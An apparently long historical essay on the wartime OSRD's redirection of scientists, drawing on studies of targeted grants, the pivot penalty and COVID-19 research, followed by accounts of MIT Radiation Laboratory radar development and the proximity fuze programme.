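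*How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of Myers's working paper, reports that targeted grants raised the number of papers by 16 to 24 per cent, with no clear change in quality. Many researchers went back to their earlier interests when the money ran out. Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal in the working paper, but was a little more favourable to directed research in the published version. There, Myers thought the more productive scientists who pursued targeted grants might more than make up for the extra cost.

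OSRD moved many physicists much further than one standard deviation without paying anything like Myers's premium. His model helps to explain how. The scientists he studied could ignore a call and continue their usual work, either by entering NIH's open competition or by not applying at all. In 1942 much of scientists' usual work had stopped. Myers's premium measures how much it takes to draw scientists away from a comfortable alternative, so it is a poor guide to what a government would have to pay when that alternative has collapsed.

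### The pivot penalty

Scientists' work may suffer after they move to a new area of research. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in nearly 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020, and in US patents. They scored each paper from zero, if it cited the same mix of journals as its author had in the previous three years, to one, if there was no overlap. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year.

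The papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for the most distant. Impact fell steadily as that distance grew, and the decline became steeper over five decades. Hill and colleagues found the decline in nearly every field of science, in patents, and among researchers at different career stages.

The pattern alone does not prove that moving causes the loss, since people may change subject because their old work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied researchers pushed to move by outside events, such as the retraction of a paper they had built on. These researchers also suffered a penalty, which makes it less likely that personal reasons for moving explain all of the loss.

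In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, the evaluator praised the data but thought that the benefits of changing subject needed more attention. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. The last point matters for OSRD because a nuclear physicist who turned to radar would have begun citing entirely different journals, so his distance score would have been close to one even if he was still using much of his technical skill.

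Newcomers may also do worse because people in the field do not trust them. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants for doctoral study were less likely to get in if they wanted to change discipline, even though they had barely begun a career in their old subject. A letter from a referee who published in the new field cut this disadvantage by about three quarters, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. The doubts about these applicants had some basis, since those who did enrol were less likely to graduate and no more likely to write exceptionally influential papers.

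In wartime, recruitment through friends served a similar purpose to a referee's letter. Compton or Conant could vouch for a physicist who knew nothing about radar, and the physicist did not have to persuade established radar scientists, because American universities had hardly any.

A government can also push scientists out of a subject without drawing them into another. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) followed American researchers who had worked with colleagues in China. As relations between the two countries worsened, these researchers had trouble getting funds and tended to change topics. Politics forced the change, as it did in the war, but nobody was offering them an organized programme to join.

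### The rush into COVID-19 research

The closest recent parallel to the wartime shift came in 2020. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the share of biomedical papers about coronaviruses rose from 0.07 per cent in 2019 to 5.3 per cent in 2020, a roughly 75-fold increase. Many of these papers came from fields that had not studied coronaviruses before, such as psychiatry and cancer research. Laboratories duplicated one another's work, and some of the effort was wasted.

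Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty in COVID-19 research as well. Papers on COVID-19 drew far more citations than other papers because interest in the subject was so widespread, but among them, papers by researchers who had moved far from their earlier work did worse. A December 2020 article in Route Fifty described clinical trials so badly designed that they wasted millions of dollars, and misleading papers by people with no expertise in the subject. It also predicted that the shift would benefit humanity and science. Both judgements may be right, because a field can gain from a rush of newcomers even if many of them produce little.

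These researchers mostly chose their own projects, and money was slow to reach many of them. NIH's ordinary process takes most of a year from application to award, though the agency could add money to existing grants more quickly. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started a private fund, Fast Grants. Scientists could apply in about half an hour, and the fund promised a decision within 48 hours. Its grants were typically between $10,000 and $500,000.

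The founders of Fast Grants later surveyed the scientists they had funded. Of those who replied, 64 per cent said that the work would not have happened without the grant. This is probably too generous, because people rarely tell a donor that they did not need the money. It is harder to dismiss that 78 per cent said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing research money however they liked. Myers found that scientists need to be offered a lot of money to work on a topic someone else has chosen, but many of these scientists wanted to change topic and felt that their funders were stopping them. Like Fast Grants, OSRD's letters of intent let researchers start before the paperwork was finished, but OSRD had usually chosen the problem first.

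### Did wartime teams avoid the penalty?

Citations cannot measure this directly because so much of the weapons research was secret. The way OSRD worked suggests that it avoided some of the penalty and accepted the rest.

NDRC avoided the penalty for moving to a distant field most simply by not asking people to move far. It preferred contractors who could start quickly, and these were usually already working close to the problem. When the problem was new, NDRC put the newcomers together in one laboratory with engineers and servicemen who knew things they did not. Psychiatrists who wrote coronavirus papers in 2020 seldom had such help, and often had no one to tell them that another group was doing the same study.

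OSRD accepted the penalty for changing fields when leaving scientists on their old problems would have been worse. Hill and colleagues found that, on average, moving far from previous work cuts a researcher's chance of a hit by about 70 per cent. If that figure applied to weapons, which is far from certain, the move would still be worth making whenever success on the new problem was worth more than about three and a half times success on the old one. A way to find submarines or aircraft in the dark was easily worth that much to a country that expected to be at war. OSRD also limited the losses from failure by using short contracts and parallel projects.

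Much also depends on who would otherwise have done the work. Virology had experienced specialists in 2020, so newcomers' papers competed with theirs for attention, money and reviewers' time. But in the autumn of 1940, very few people in the United States knew how to build radar at ten-centimetre wavelengths, and a nuclear physicist with a talent for radio equipment was about as well qualified as anyone available.

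## Radar

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and detecting the small part that bounces back. It became OSRD's largest research programme, although the US Navy, the US Army and the British all had working radar before NDRC existed. The sets they had in service used wavelengths of about 1.5 metres or more, which required large antennas. The physicists whom OSRD brought together at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, built radar that used wavelengths of ten centimetres or less.

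### Why the wavelength mattered

Most radar of the period sent out radio energy in short pulses and detected the echoes in the gaps between them. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the delay gives the distance. If an echo arrives after 100 millionths of a second, the waves have travelled 30 kilometres out and back, so the target is 15 kilometres away. The antenna concentrates the waves into a beam, and the operator finds the target's direction by turning the antenna until the echo is strongest.

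A narrower beam gives a more accurate direction. The beam's width in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees) is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a dish 75 centimetres across, which fits in the nose of an aircraft, therefore produces a beam about 8 degrees wide. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength is twice the width of the dish, so the rule is no longer accurate, but the waves would spread out in almost every direction. An 8-degree beam at that wavelength would take an antenna about 11 metres across, the wingspan of a Spitfire.

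In 1940, British night fighters used radar with a 1.5-metre wavelength. As the National Defense Research Committee explained in its 1946 summary report on radar, these sets sent out such a broad beam that much of it hit the ground, and the echoes hid any aircraft further away than the fighter's own height. A fighter flying at 2,000 metres could not detect a bomber 3,000 metres away, and a bomber could escape by flying low. A narrow beam pointed straight ahead would miss the ground.

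Narrow beams also put more of the power on the target, which increased the range, and they could show two aircraft close together as separate echoes. They were harder to jam, because an enemy transmitter had to be inside the beam to have much effect. At sea, waves reflected from the water cancel those that travel directly, which leaves a blind zone just above the surface. Shorter waves make that zone thinner, so a ship could detect other ships and surfaced submarines from much further away.

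### Radar before the Rad Lab

Robert Page, an engineer at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, first detected an aircraft with radio pulses in December 1934. The echo was so muddled with the outgoing pulse that Page was disappointed for a couple of days, according to *New Eye for the Navy* (Allison, 1981). His supervisors let him continue, and in May 1940 the Navy received the first production model of its CXAM radar, which warned large ships of aircraft. The Army's Signal Corps designed the SCR-268 to direct searchlights and anti-aircraft guns, and the SCR-270 to give early warning. An SCR-270 detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor when they were more than 200 kilometres away, but the Army ignored its operators' report.

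NDRC's historians doubted that even two dozen people in the United States were working full time on pulse radar when the European war began, while a single British laboratory had between 200 and 300. Even so, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), German and American prototypes were better than almost all the British sets in 1939. But Britain had built a system that passed radar warnings quickly to its fighters, which neither Germany nor the United States had.

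Radio engineers already knew that shorter waves would give sharper beams, but they could not produce short waves with enough power. An aircraft reflects only a tiny fraction of the energy that reaches it, so radar needed pulses of thousands of watts. The klystron, a tube developed at Stanford University, gave about one watt at 12 centimetres. In 1939 an engineer at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) reported 20 watts at 8 centimetres from an early type of magnetron.

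NDRC chose to work on these short waves, or microwaves, partly because they seemed too speculative for the Army and Navy laboratories in wartime. Compton gave the job to Alfred Loomis, a lawyer and amateur physicist who did microwave experiments in his own laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. Loomis's committee spent the summer of 1940 visiting companies, universities and military laboratories, and found nobody close to making a suitable tube.

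### The magnetron and the Tizard mission

Two physicists at the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, had already solved the problem. The Admiralty was paying their group to find a powerful source of microwaves, and in November 1939 they sketched a new kind of magnetron in a single afternoon. Allison thinks they succeeded where others had failed largely because they were new to the field, did not know most of the published designs and reasoned from first principles.

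The cavity magnetron is a copper cylinder with a large hole through the middle and a ring of smaller holes around it, each joined to the central hole by a narrow slit. A heated cathode in the central hole gives off electrons, which a high voltage pulls towards the copper. A magnet bends their paths so that they circle the cathode. As they sweep past the slits, they set up rapid electrical oscillations in the smaller holes, much as air blown across the top of a bottle makes a note. The size of the holes determines the wavelength.

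Randall and Boot first switched on their tube on 21 February 1940, and within a day it produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres. By June the Birmingham group and the British General Electric Company had a version that a factory could make and that produced 10-kilowatt pulses. That was 500 times the power RCA had reported, although part of the gain probably came from concentrating the energy into very short pulses, as radar requires.

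Henry Tizard, a British government scientist whose committee had overseen the start of Britain's radar work, wanted to share such secrets with the United States in return for help with production. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the radar research, objected that the Americans had nothing to teach Britain and that British factories would soon be able to make enough. The government agreed to Tizard's plan only after Germany had overrun the Low Countries and was defeating France. On 8 July 1940 the British ambassador told Roosevelt that Britain would disclose its radar without bargaining for anything in return. The British still hoped to use the American radio industry.

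Tizard reached Washington in late August, and the rest of his mission followed with documents, films and one of the first dozen production magnetrons. The head of the Signal Corps at first did not want NDRC to see the British information, but the services allowed it within days. Two members of the mission showed the magnetron to Loomis and his colleagues at Tuxedo Park on the last weekend of September. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories ran it on 6 October and began copying it the next day. They delivered the first five copies on 18 November.

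Edward Bowen, one of the mission's radar experts, thought its biggest achievement was persuading admirals and generals that they had to have radar. He was judging his own work, but the Navy's actions support him. After comparing equipment with the British, the Naval Research Laboratory admitted that the Navy was behind in every category of radar in use. On 4 October the Chief of Naval Operations authorized the laboratory to increase its number of radar engineers several-fold.

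### The start of the Rad Lab

Loomis's committee wanted a central laboratory on the British model, run by civilians and staffed mainly by university physicists. It first planned to use a hangar at Bolling Field, an Army airfield in Washington. That plan ran into delays, and NDRC could run a laboratory only through a contractor. The committee settled on MIT, whose engineers had already worked on microwaves. Compton, MIT's president, did not hear the proposal until 17 October. He agreed and telephoned the university to ask for space.

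On 25 October the NDRC approved $455,000 for the first year and a staff of fifty. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, did much of the recruiting, since physicists trusted him enough to consider a job he could not describe. He and his colleagues approached many of them at the end of the month at an MIT conference on applied nuclear physics, which about 600 physicists attended. The laboratory took its name from Lawrence's laboratory in California so that outsiders would assume it did nuclear physics, which seemed harmless at the time.

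The laboratory began work on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists. Bowen, who had stayed behind to advise the Americans, had already set out the specifications for a night-fighter set, and the committee had ordered the main parts from industry. On 4 January 1941 the physicists picked up echoes from buildings across the Charles River, two days ahead of schedule. MIT and the government did not sign the contract until 5 February, by which time the laboratory had a working radar.

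Detecting aircraft was harder, and some observers doubted that the set could do it. The physicists also had to send and receive through a single antenna, although the outgoing pulse was strong enough to burn out the crystal in the receiver. They protected the crystal at first with a klystron and later with special switching tubes. On 7 February they detected an aircraft and telephoned the news to a gloomy meeting of Loomis's committee in Washington, which voted to continue.

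The laboratory had begun with three projects: the night-fighter set, a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns, and Loran, a long-range navigation system that used radio pulses from ground stations. On 27 March, several of the scientists tried the night-fighter set on a flight over the sea and detected a surfaced submarine three miles away. Finding submarines soon became a more important use for the equipment than finding bombers. By the end of 1941 the British were less worried about night bombers, and the American night fighter was late. Early in 1942, when German submarines were sinking ships off the Atlantic coast, the laboratory used parts meant for night fighters to build search radar for ten patrol bombers, which soon found and sank submarines.

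Some of the laboratory's founders had expected to finish the basic research within a year and disband. Instead the staff grew to about 450 by the start of 1942, 1,700 by the end of that year, 2,700 by the end of 1943 and nearly 4,000 at its peak. As the laboratory grew, it kept separate groups for components, such as magnetrons and receivers, and for complete systems, such as ship radar, so people designing a new set could use components that colleagues had improved for other purposes.

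The staff also asked officers to describe their tactical problems instead of specifying the size and weight of a set. The scientists then proposed both a design and a way to use it. By early 1945 about fifty officers visited on an average day.

### The SCR-584, from the roof to the battlefield

The gun-laying project relied on conical scanning, a method Loomis proposed. A fixed beam shows only that an aircraft is somewhere inside it. In conical scanning, the beam points slightly to one side of the dish's axis and rotates around that axis. The echo stays steady if the aircraft is on the axis, but if the aircraft is a little above it, the echo is strongest whenever the beam swings upwards. A circuit turns this variation into a voltage that drives the dish's motors until the variation disappears, so the radar follows the aircraft automatically.

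The group showed a crude version on the roof in February 1941, using parts borrowed from the night-fighter project. General Electric delivered a powered machine-gun turret in late May. The physicists mounted a dish on it and could then track a target automatically from side to side and up and down. In July, without a request from the Army or Navy, they began building the XT-1, a radar set in a truck. Two aircraft flying close together could make the dish swing from one to the other. To prevent this, the physicists had the receiver accept echoes only during a very short interval, which excluded any aircraft not at the chosen distance.

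The Army's Coast Artillery Board tested the XT-1 in February 1942. It located targets to within 0.06 degrees in direction and 20 yards in distance. The Army's existing SCR-268 was accurate to about one degree. At ten kilometres, that puts the guns off by about 175 metres, compared with about 10 metres for the XT-1. The Army concluded that the XT-1 was better than anything else it had tested for the purpose, and proposed a new set based on it, the SCR-584.

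The factory version, the SCR-584, largely copied the XT-1. It served in Italy and the Pacific, and later aimed guns at V-1 flying bombs. One Rad Lab representative visited every Pacific base that had an SCR-584 and followed one ashore on Luzon, in the Philippines, a few hours after the first troops. Air forces in Europe also used it to guide their own aircraft in bad weather, which its designers had not planned. NDRC, which had paid for the radar, called its combat record brilliant. The Army's test is better evidence of how much it improved on earlier equipment.

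Conical scanning did not succeed everywhere. The Navy ordered a gun radar based on it, the Mark 9, but installed none because it cancelled the gun director the radar was meant to work with. The laboratory also put much work into radar for aircraft guns, but the Allies destroyed the German and Japanese air forces without using it much.

### Getting radar into production

The Rad Lab's founders expected production to be simple. They would build a rough working model, the Army or Navy would test it, and a manufacturer would do the rest. This plan worked in only a few cases, mostly with Western Electric, which had many experienced subcontractors and Bell Laboratories to do its engineering.

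Few companies outside the large radio firms knew enough to turn a laboratory radar set into a factory product, and by 1942 those firms had more war work than they could handle. A radar set also contained dozens of parts that nobody had mass-produced before, including new tubes and the metal pipes, called waveguides, that carry microwaves. Different subcontractors made these parts, and they could not check their work because the test equipment did not exist. Somebody had to design that equipment and find a factory to make it at the same time as the radar.

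The laboratory set up a transition office to look for manufacturers, including firms from outside the radio industry. A car maker produced the precision antenna mounts for the SCR-584, and a lock maker produced waveguide parts. A company's engineers came to the laboratory to learn about the device, then drew up their own designs for the laboratory to approve. The company built and tested prototypes before setting up a production line, and often received a small order first to gain experience.

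For a complete radar set, the Rad Lab, the main contractor and the Army or Navy usually formed a joint committee to settle the design, schedule and choice of subcontractors. Each set also had a Rad Lab project engineer who stayed with it from the first design through production and into service. In the last two years of the war, manufacturers' engineers generally joined a project almost at the start. The electronics company Philco took one set from prototype to full-scale production in nine months by making full use of the laboratory's staff and facilities.

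When the services could not wait for a factory, the Rad Lab built sets itself. It shared this work with the Research Construction Company, a model shop that NDRC supported nearby. The shop's first big order was for fifty harbour-surveillance radars, which it completed in 1942. By August 1945 the laboratory and the shop had supplied about $25 million worth of equipment, a tiny part of the radar that the services bought. Factories built the rest, and by June 1943 they had delivered nearly 6,000 sets that the Rad Lab had designed and had orders for 22,000 more.

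### Jamming enemy radar

Shortly after Pearl Harbor, the NDRC began work with the Navy and the Signal Corps on ways to defeat enemy radar. Radar had to detect the faint echo of a signal that had travelled to the target and back, while a jamming signal travelled only one way, so a modest transmitter on a bomber could drown out the bomber's echo. Aircraft could also drop chaff, strips of metal foil whose echoes hid those of the aircraft.

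The Rad Lab first handled radar jamming in a division under Frederick Terman, an electrical engineer from Stanford. Gross and Sampat explain that the work needed different staff and stricter secrecy, so the division soon moved to Harvard and became the Radio Research Laboratory, with its own contract and its own NDRC division. The laboratory employed about 800 people at its peak. The armed forces bought about $300 million worth of jamming equipment during the war, a tenth of what they spent on radar.

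### How much OSRD added

By July 1945 the Army and Navy had received about $3 billion worth of radar and related equipment. NDRC estimated that its scientists had helped develop nearly half of it. The rest came from the services' own laboratories and companies working directly for them.

| Group | Main contributions |
|---|---|
| Naval Research Laboratory | Pulse radar from 1934; the CXAM; the ASB, an airborne search radar that companies built in larger numbers than any other Navy model |
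| Army Signal Corps | The SCR-268 and SCR-270, which stayed in service throughout the war |
| British laboratories | The cavity magnetron; the first airborne radar in service; the idea of a map-like display; a more sensitive receiver |
| Bell Laboratories and Western Electric | American copies of the magnetron; most of the Navy's gun radar; the final design of the SCR-720 night-fighter set |
| Rad Lab | The first American microwave pulse radar; the SCR-584; the SG search radar for ships; Loran |

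NDRC's radar programme had put no microwave sets into combat by the end of 1941. Allison found that the Navy had installed 79 radar sets on its ships by 18 December, developed by its own laboratory and the companies it dealt with. The Navy's ASB radar, of which companies built over 26,000, also owed more to the Naval Research Laboratory and British antenna designs than to OSRD.

The British contributed much more than the magnetron. When the two countries compared experimental night-fighter sets in England in the summer of 1941, the American set had a much more powerful transmitter and the British set had a more sensitive receiver. Each side then adopted the other's better parts.

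Gross and Sampat credit the Rad Lab with work on more than 100 radar systems. NDRC put the number at about 100 in one chapter of its report and about 150 in another, probably because the lower figure leaves out designs that never came close to use. NDRC spent about $141 million on radar and Loran, and calculated that each dollar of research led to more than ten dollars' worth of equipment. That ratio shows that the armed forces wanted the results, but it overstates OSRD's contribution because it includes sets that companies and other laboratories helped design.

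The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes much of the American improvement to central direction, which OSRD provided and Germany and Japan lacked. The comparison covers only four countries, and the United States also had British help and a large radio industry, so it cannot show how much the organization mattered by itself. Bell Laboratories was already working on microwave radar for the Army and Navy in 1940, and with the magnetron it would probably have produced some good sets without OSRD.

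OSRD's rivals at the Naval Research Laboratory were best placed to judge the Rad Lab, since they had less reason than NDRC to flatter it. Page at first felt that the newcomers were stealing his work, but later said they had achieved things his group could never have done in the time. The admiral who ran the laboratory had fought hard to keep naval research under his control, but he eventually conceded that the laboratory could never have mobilized the university professors as NDRC did.

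## The proximity fuze

Radar let gunners locate aircraft much more accurately, but their shells still had to explode at the right moment. The proximity fuze, which had a tiny radio in the nose of the shell, removed the need to predict that moment. Gross and Sampat count it among OSRD's most important military results. A group called Section T developed the fuze under Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution.

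### Why time fuzes missed

An anti-aircraft shell rarely hits an aircraft directly, so it has to explode nearby and do its damage with fragments. In 1940 gunners used clockwork time fuzes, which they set just before firing to go off after a chosen number of seconds. According to *VT Fuzes*, a chapter of the Navy's official history of its Bureau of Ordnance (Rowland and Boyd, 1953), the clockwork was usually accurate to a few hundredths of a second, even though the gun accelerated it at 20,000 times the acceleration of gravity.

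Gunners added further errors because they had to estimate the distance to the aircraft, set the fuze by hand, and guess how many seconds would pass between setting it and firing.

Small timing errors mattered because the shell moved so fast. According to the U.S. Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (1945), a 5-inch shell took about 5 seconds to travel 4,200 yards and about 13 seconds to travel 7,500. Between those distances it averaged about 410 yards a second, so a fuze that went off a tenth of a second late burst about 40 yards past the intended point. Radar could correct errors in the distance, but not errors in the clock or its setting. The proximity fuzes that replaced the clockwork ones went off within about 23 yards of the target.

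### How the fuze worked

The fuze had to fit into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle. It contained a radio transmitter and receiver, an amplifier, a battery, and a small explosive charge with safety devices.

The transmitter sent out a continuous radio wave during the flight, and an aircraft in its path reflected some of the wave back. Because the shell and the aircraft were approaching each other, the echo returned at a slightly higher frequency, just as an approaching siren sounds higher. This is the Doppler effect. When the outgoing and returning waves combined, the small difference between their frequencies appeared as a regular ripple in the strength of the signal:

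ripple frequency = 2 × closing speed × radio frequency ÷ speed of light

The formula has a factor of 2 because the motion raises the frequency once on the way out and again on the way back. If a shell travelling at 400 metres a second meets an aircraft flying towards it at 100, the closing speed is 500 metres a second. At a radio frequency of 200 megahertz, about what wartime fuzes used, the ripple's frequency is 2 × 500 × 200,000,000 ÷ 300,000,000, or about 670 cycles a second. This is an audible frequency, so the fuze could use the same kind of amplifier as a hearing aid. The shell covered the last 20 metres in a twenty-fifth of a second, which gave about 27 ripples.

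The ripple grew as the shell approached its target. At about 70 feet it was strong enough to trigger a thyratron, a tube that acts as an electronic switch. The thyratron released the electricity stored in a condenser into a small detonator, which set off the main charge. The designers also had to match the moment of firing to the pattern in which the fragments flew, or the shell would destroy itself without damaging the target.

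The first fuzes ran on dry batteries, which lasted up to a year in good conditions but only three months in the South Pacific. The National Carbon Company replaced them with a battery that kept its liquid electrolyte in a glass capsule. The shock of firing broke the glass, and the shell's spin, nearly 500 turns a second, flung the electrolyte outwards between thin plates, and the battery began to produce current. Until then the battery was inert, so it could be stored indefinitely.

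A second device used the shell's spin to protect the gun crew. *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962), a history from the laboratory that ran the project, describes a tiny mercury switch that short-circuited the detonator until the spin forced the mercury out through a porous wall. By then the shell was well clear of the gun.

### The British idea and Section T

Inventors in several countries had patented proximity fuzes before the war, and the Bureau of Ordnance had considered one that would respond to the heat of an aircraft's engine. In July 1940 members of NDRC and the Navy agreed that some kind of proximity fuze was practical. The Navy asked NDRC for one on 12 August. Five days later NDRC created Section T, named for Tuve's initial, to develop it.

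The Tizard mission, which brought the magnetron to Washington that September, also described British work on fuzes. Military Wiki's *Proximity fuze* credits the idea of a radio fuze for shells to British researchers, particularly W. A. S. Butement and Samuel Curran, and states that the American fuze used Butement's circuit with only minor changes. The British had not made it work in an anti-aircraft shell, and success looked unlikely. The Americans had decided to build a fuze before they saw the British work, but they probably owed its basic design to Britain. They then made the design rugged enough to be fired from a gun and manufactured it by the million.

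Section T started with several approaches but soon dropped fuzes that responded to sound, heat, static electricity or magnetism. It nearly finished one that used a photoelectric cell to detect an aircraft's shadow, but this worked only in daylight. In July 1941 Tuve's group took responsibility for shells alone, and the National Bureau of Standards, which had joined the project in November 1940, took on the fuzes for bombs and rockets. Bombs and rockets did not spin, so their fuzes needed a different design, which NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* describes.

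### Making vacuum tubes survive a gun

The fuze needed five vacuum tubes, and many engineers doubted that anyone could build a glass tube that would withstand being fired from a gun. In an encouraging early test, Section T fixed a small commercial tube to a lead ball and dropped it from the top of the cyclotron building. The tube survived a shock of 20,000 times gravity, according to a National Academies Press memoir of Richard Roberts, who led the work on the radio fuze.

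Starting in September 1940, the group tested hearing-aid tubes and other miniature tubes by spinning them in centrifuges, dropping them on concrete and firing them from a homemade gun. They also learned to fire shells straight up and recover them to see what had broken. Some tubes collapsed completely, but many stayed mostly intact, so engineers could strengthen the existing designs instead of inventing a new kind of tube. After repeated redesign and test firing, a complete fuze worked at the end of its flight in September 1941.

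Tuve wanted more help from the armed forces than they were giving. *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze* (Allard, 1982) quotes his complaint that month that it was "absurd to expect civilians with no experience whatever to anticipate every difficulty". He asked officers to offer advice without waiting for questions. The Navy later assigned Commander William Parsons, who understood both the engineering and the fleet's needs and stayed with the fuze until it reached combat. Allard, a naval historian, thinks this partnership and the technical leaders' freedom to spend money were main reasons for the project's success. Most OSRD projects had less helpful liaison officers.

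### When the fuze was good enough

Tuve wanted his staff to save time, not money, and told them, "I don't want any damn fool in this laboratory to save money." The Bureau of Ordnance agreed to accept the fuzes if half of them worked. This was very low by normal standards, but a shell that exploded near its target half the time would still be far better than one with a time fuze.

On 29 January 1942, gunners fired a batch of fuzes from a trial production line, and 52 per cent went off above the water at the end of a five-mile flight. The Navy immediately told the Crosley Corporation to begin pilot production, although nobody had yet fired the fuze at anything resembling an aircraft. By the time that test took place in April, with a light plane hanging from a balloon as the target, the Navy had committed more than $50 million. In this crash programme, the Navy put speed ahead of cost. It paid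 for factories before the design was finished and would have lost most of the money if the fuze had failed.

The designers were much stricter about safety than about duds, and their standard allowed no more than one shell in a million to explode at the muzzle. A dud wasted a shell, but a premature explosion could kill the gun crew and might have turned the whole fleet against the fuze.

The final trial took place on 12 August 1942 in Chesapeake Bay. The cruiser *Cleveland*, whose crew were mostly new recruits, was to fire at radio-controlled planes for two days. Howeth, who was on board, recalls in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) that four bursts brought down all three planes early on the first day. By then, factory-made fuzes had worked 70 per cent of the time in tests. The Navy assumed 65 per cent in its calculations at the end of the war, so about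 a third of the shells probably still failed to go off.

### From a garage to 22 million fuzes

By early 1942 Section T had outgrown the Carnegie Institution. In March OSRD moved it out of NDRC and put it directly under Bush, and Johns Hopkins University agreed to run a new laboratory for it, which Tuve called the Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory began work on 1 May in a garage in Silver Spring, Maryland, and its staff grew from about 100 in 1942 to 700 in 1944. In December 1944 the Navy took over the whole programme from OSRD.

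The tubes were harder to manufacture than to design. Five companies developed tubes strong enough to fire from a gun, but by Tuve's account in 1944 only one could make enough of them. Of the others, one never got beyond laboratory quantities, two reached 4,000 and 20,000 a day, and one made two million tubes so variable that Section T put them aside. Sylvania, the successful firm, spread the work over 23 plants. In the last months of the war it made more than 400,000 tubes a day, enough for five in each of the 70,000 fuzes assembled daily. Before the war the whole American industry had made about 600,000 tubes a day.

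The laboratory kept changing the fuze after production began, which annoyed the companies. Crosley told Section T that it needed two weeks, new blueprints and seven approvals to change one type of component. A member of the section went to the assembly line and found that the workers only needed a different basket of parts. Eventually OSRD's staff took charge of research and testing, company engineers ran the lines, and the Navy approved design changes.

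Output rose from 500 fuzes a day in October 1942 to more than 40,000 a day at the end of 1944. Factories had made 22,073,481 by 14 August 1945. The count for the end of 1943 is less certain. Rowland and Boyd give almost two million, while the laboratory's history gives 1.29 million for the American services. The number of firms involved depends on which ones are included. The Navy had contracts with 87 companies at the end of 1944, Carnegie Science counts 112, and more than 2,000 firms supplied the assembly plants.

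The cost of a fuze fell from $732 in the experimental stage to $18 in 1945. The Navy's contracts totaled about $1.01 billion, or roughly $46 a fuze, and even in 1945 they were about twice $18 for each fuze delivered. They probably included factories and fuzes still on order when the war ended, so the $18 is a price for late production, not an average cost. OSRD authorized $26.4 million in research contracts for Section T, less than 3 per cent of what the Navy committed to production.

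### Keeping it secret

The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the American and British war effort, banned the fuze wherever the enemy might recover a dud, which in practice confined it to the open sea for most of two years. They feared that Germany or Japan would copy the fuze or, more easily, build a transmitter that set it off early. The Navy kept the fuze out of the Mediterranean for about six months after its first use in the Pacific because it expected the Germans to be better than the Japanese at detecting and analysing radio signals.

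Factory workers generally did not know what they were making, and even the word "proximity" was secret. The fuze was called VT. According to Rowland and Boyd, the letters stood for "variable time", a name a naval officer chose because it revealed nothing, but the U.S. Navy's *VT Fuzes for Projectiles and Spin-Stabilized Rockets* (1946) states that they stood for nothing.

The fuze stayed secret, although perhaps a million people worked on it or used it. After the war the Navy learned that the Germans had understood the principle but had been unable to manufacture such a fuze, so a captured one might have been little use to them as a model. They could still have learned from it which frequencies to jam. It is therefore hard to judge whether the ban was justified, given that the armies fought in Italy and Normandy without the fuze.

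### At sea

The first 5,000 fuzed shells left California in November 1942. Three scientists from the laboratory, commissioned as naval officers, went along to teach the crews how to use them. On 5 January 1943 the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber with its second salvo.

The Navy's October 1945 summary lists how many 5-inch shells of each kind its ships fired at aircraft and how many aircraft it credited to each kind. Its printed ratios for 1943 do not match its totals, so the ratios below come from the totals.

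| Year | Time fuze: shells fired | Aircraft | Shells per aircraft | Proximity fuze: shells fired | Aircraft | Shells per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 15,110 | 60 | 252 | none | none | none |
| 1943 | 27,242 | 46 | 592 | 9,128 | 61 | 150 |
| 1944 | 72,902 | 63 | 1,157 | 32,826 | 78 | 421 |
| 1945 | 108,516 | 173 | 627 | 75,961 | 207.5 | 366 |
| Whole war | 223,770 | 342 | 654 | 117,915 | 346.5 | 340 |

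From 1943 to 1945, a proximity-fuzed shell was a little over twice as likely as a time-fuzed one to bring down an aircraft. The Navy's analysts put the advantage higher, at about three to one. The table shows the advantage falling from four to one in 1943 to less than two to one in 1945, although Rowland and Boyd write that improvements eventually raised it to about four to one. In 1945 many of the attackers were slow aircraft with badly trained pilots, which may have narrowed the gap.

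The comparison within each year is useful because the same kinds of gun, with much the same radar and gun directors, fired both shells. It is imperfect because the fast carrier groups, which fired a high proportion of proximity fuzes, also had the best equipment. That biases the comparison in the fuze's favor, but these groups also faced better aircraft than other ships did. The half aircraft in the table suggests that the Navy sometimes split the credit when it could not tell which shell had done the damage.

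Comparisons between years are much less reliable, because later in the war more ships fired at each target, they opened fire at longer range, and more attacks came at night. Ships used fewer shells per aircraft in 1942, without any proximity fuzes, than they did with the new fuze in 1944.

The fuze was only one part of the fleet's defence. Proximity-fuzed shells accounted for about 15 per cent of the aircraft that naval guns shot down, while the 40-millimetre guns, which had to score a direct hit, accounted for a third.

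### Against the V-1

The German V-1 was a pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead. The first ones reached England on 13 June 1944, and from the 15th Germany launched them in large numbers. They flew straight but fast. At 2,000 to 3,000 feet, they were too high for light guns and crossed the sky too quickly for heavy mobile guns. At first the British guns stood on the hills south of London. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded the defences, reported in a despatch printed by The London Gazette in 1948 that fighters had destroyed 883 of the 1,192 V-1s brought down by 13 July.

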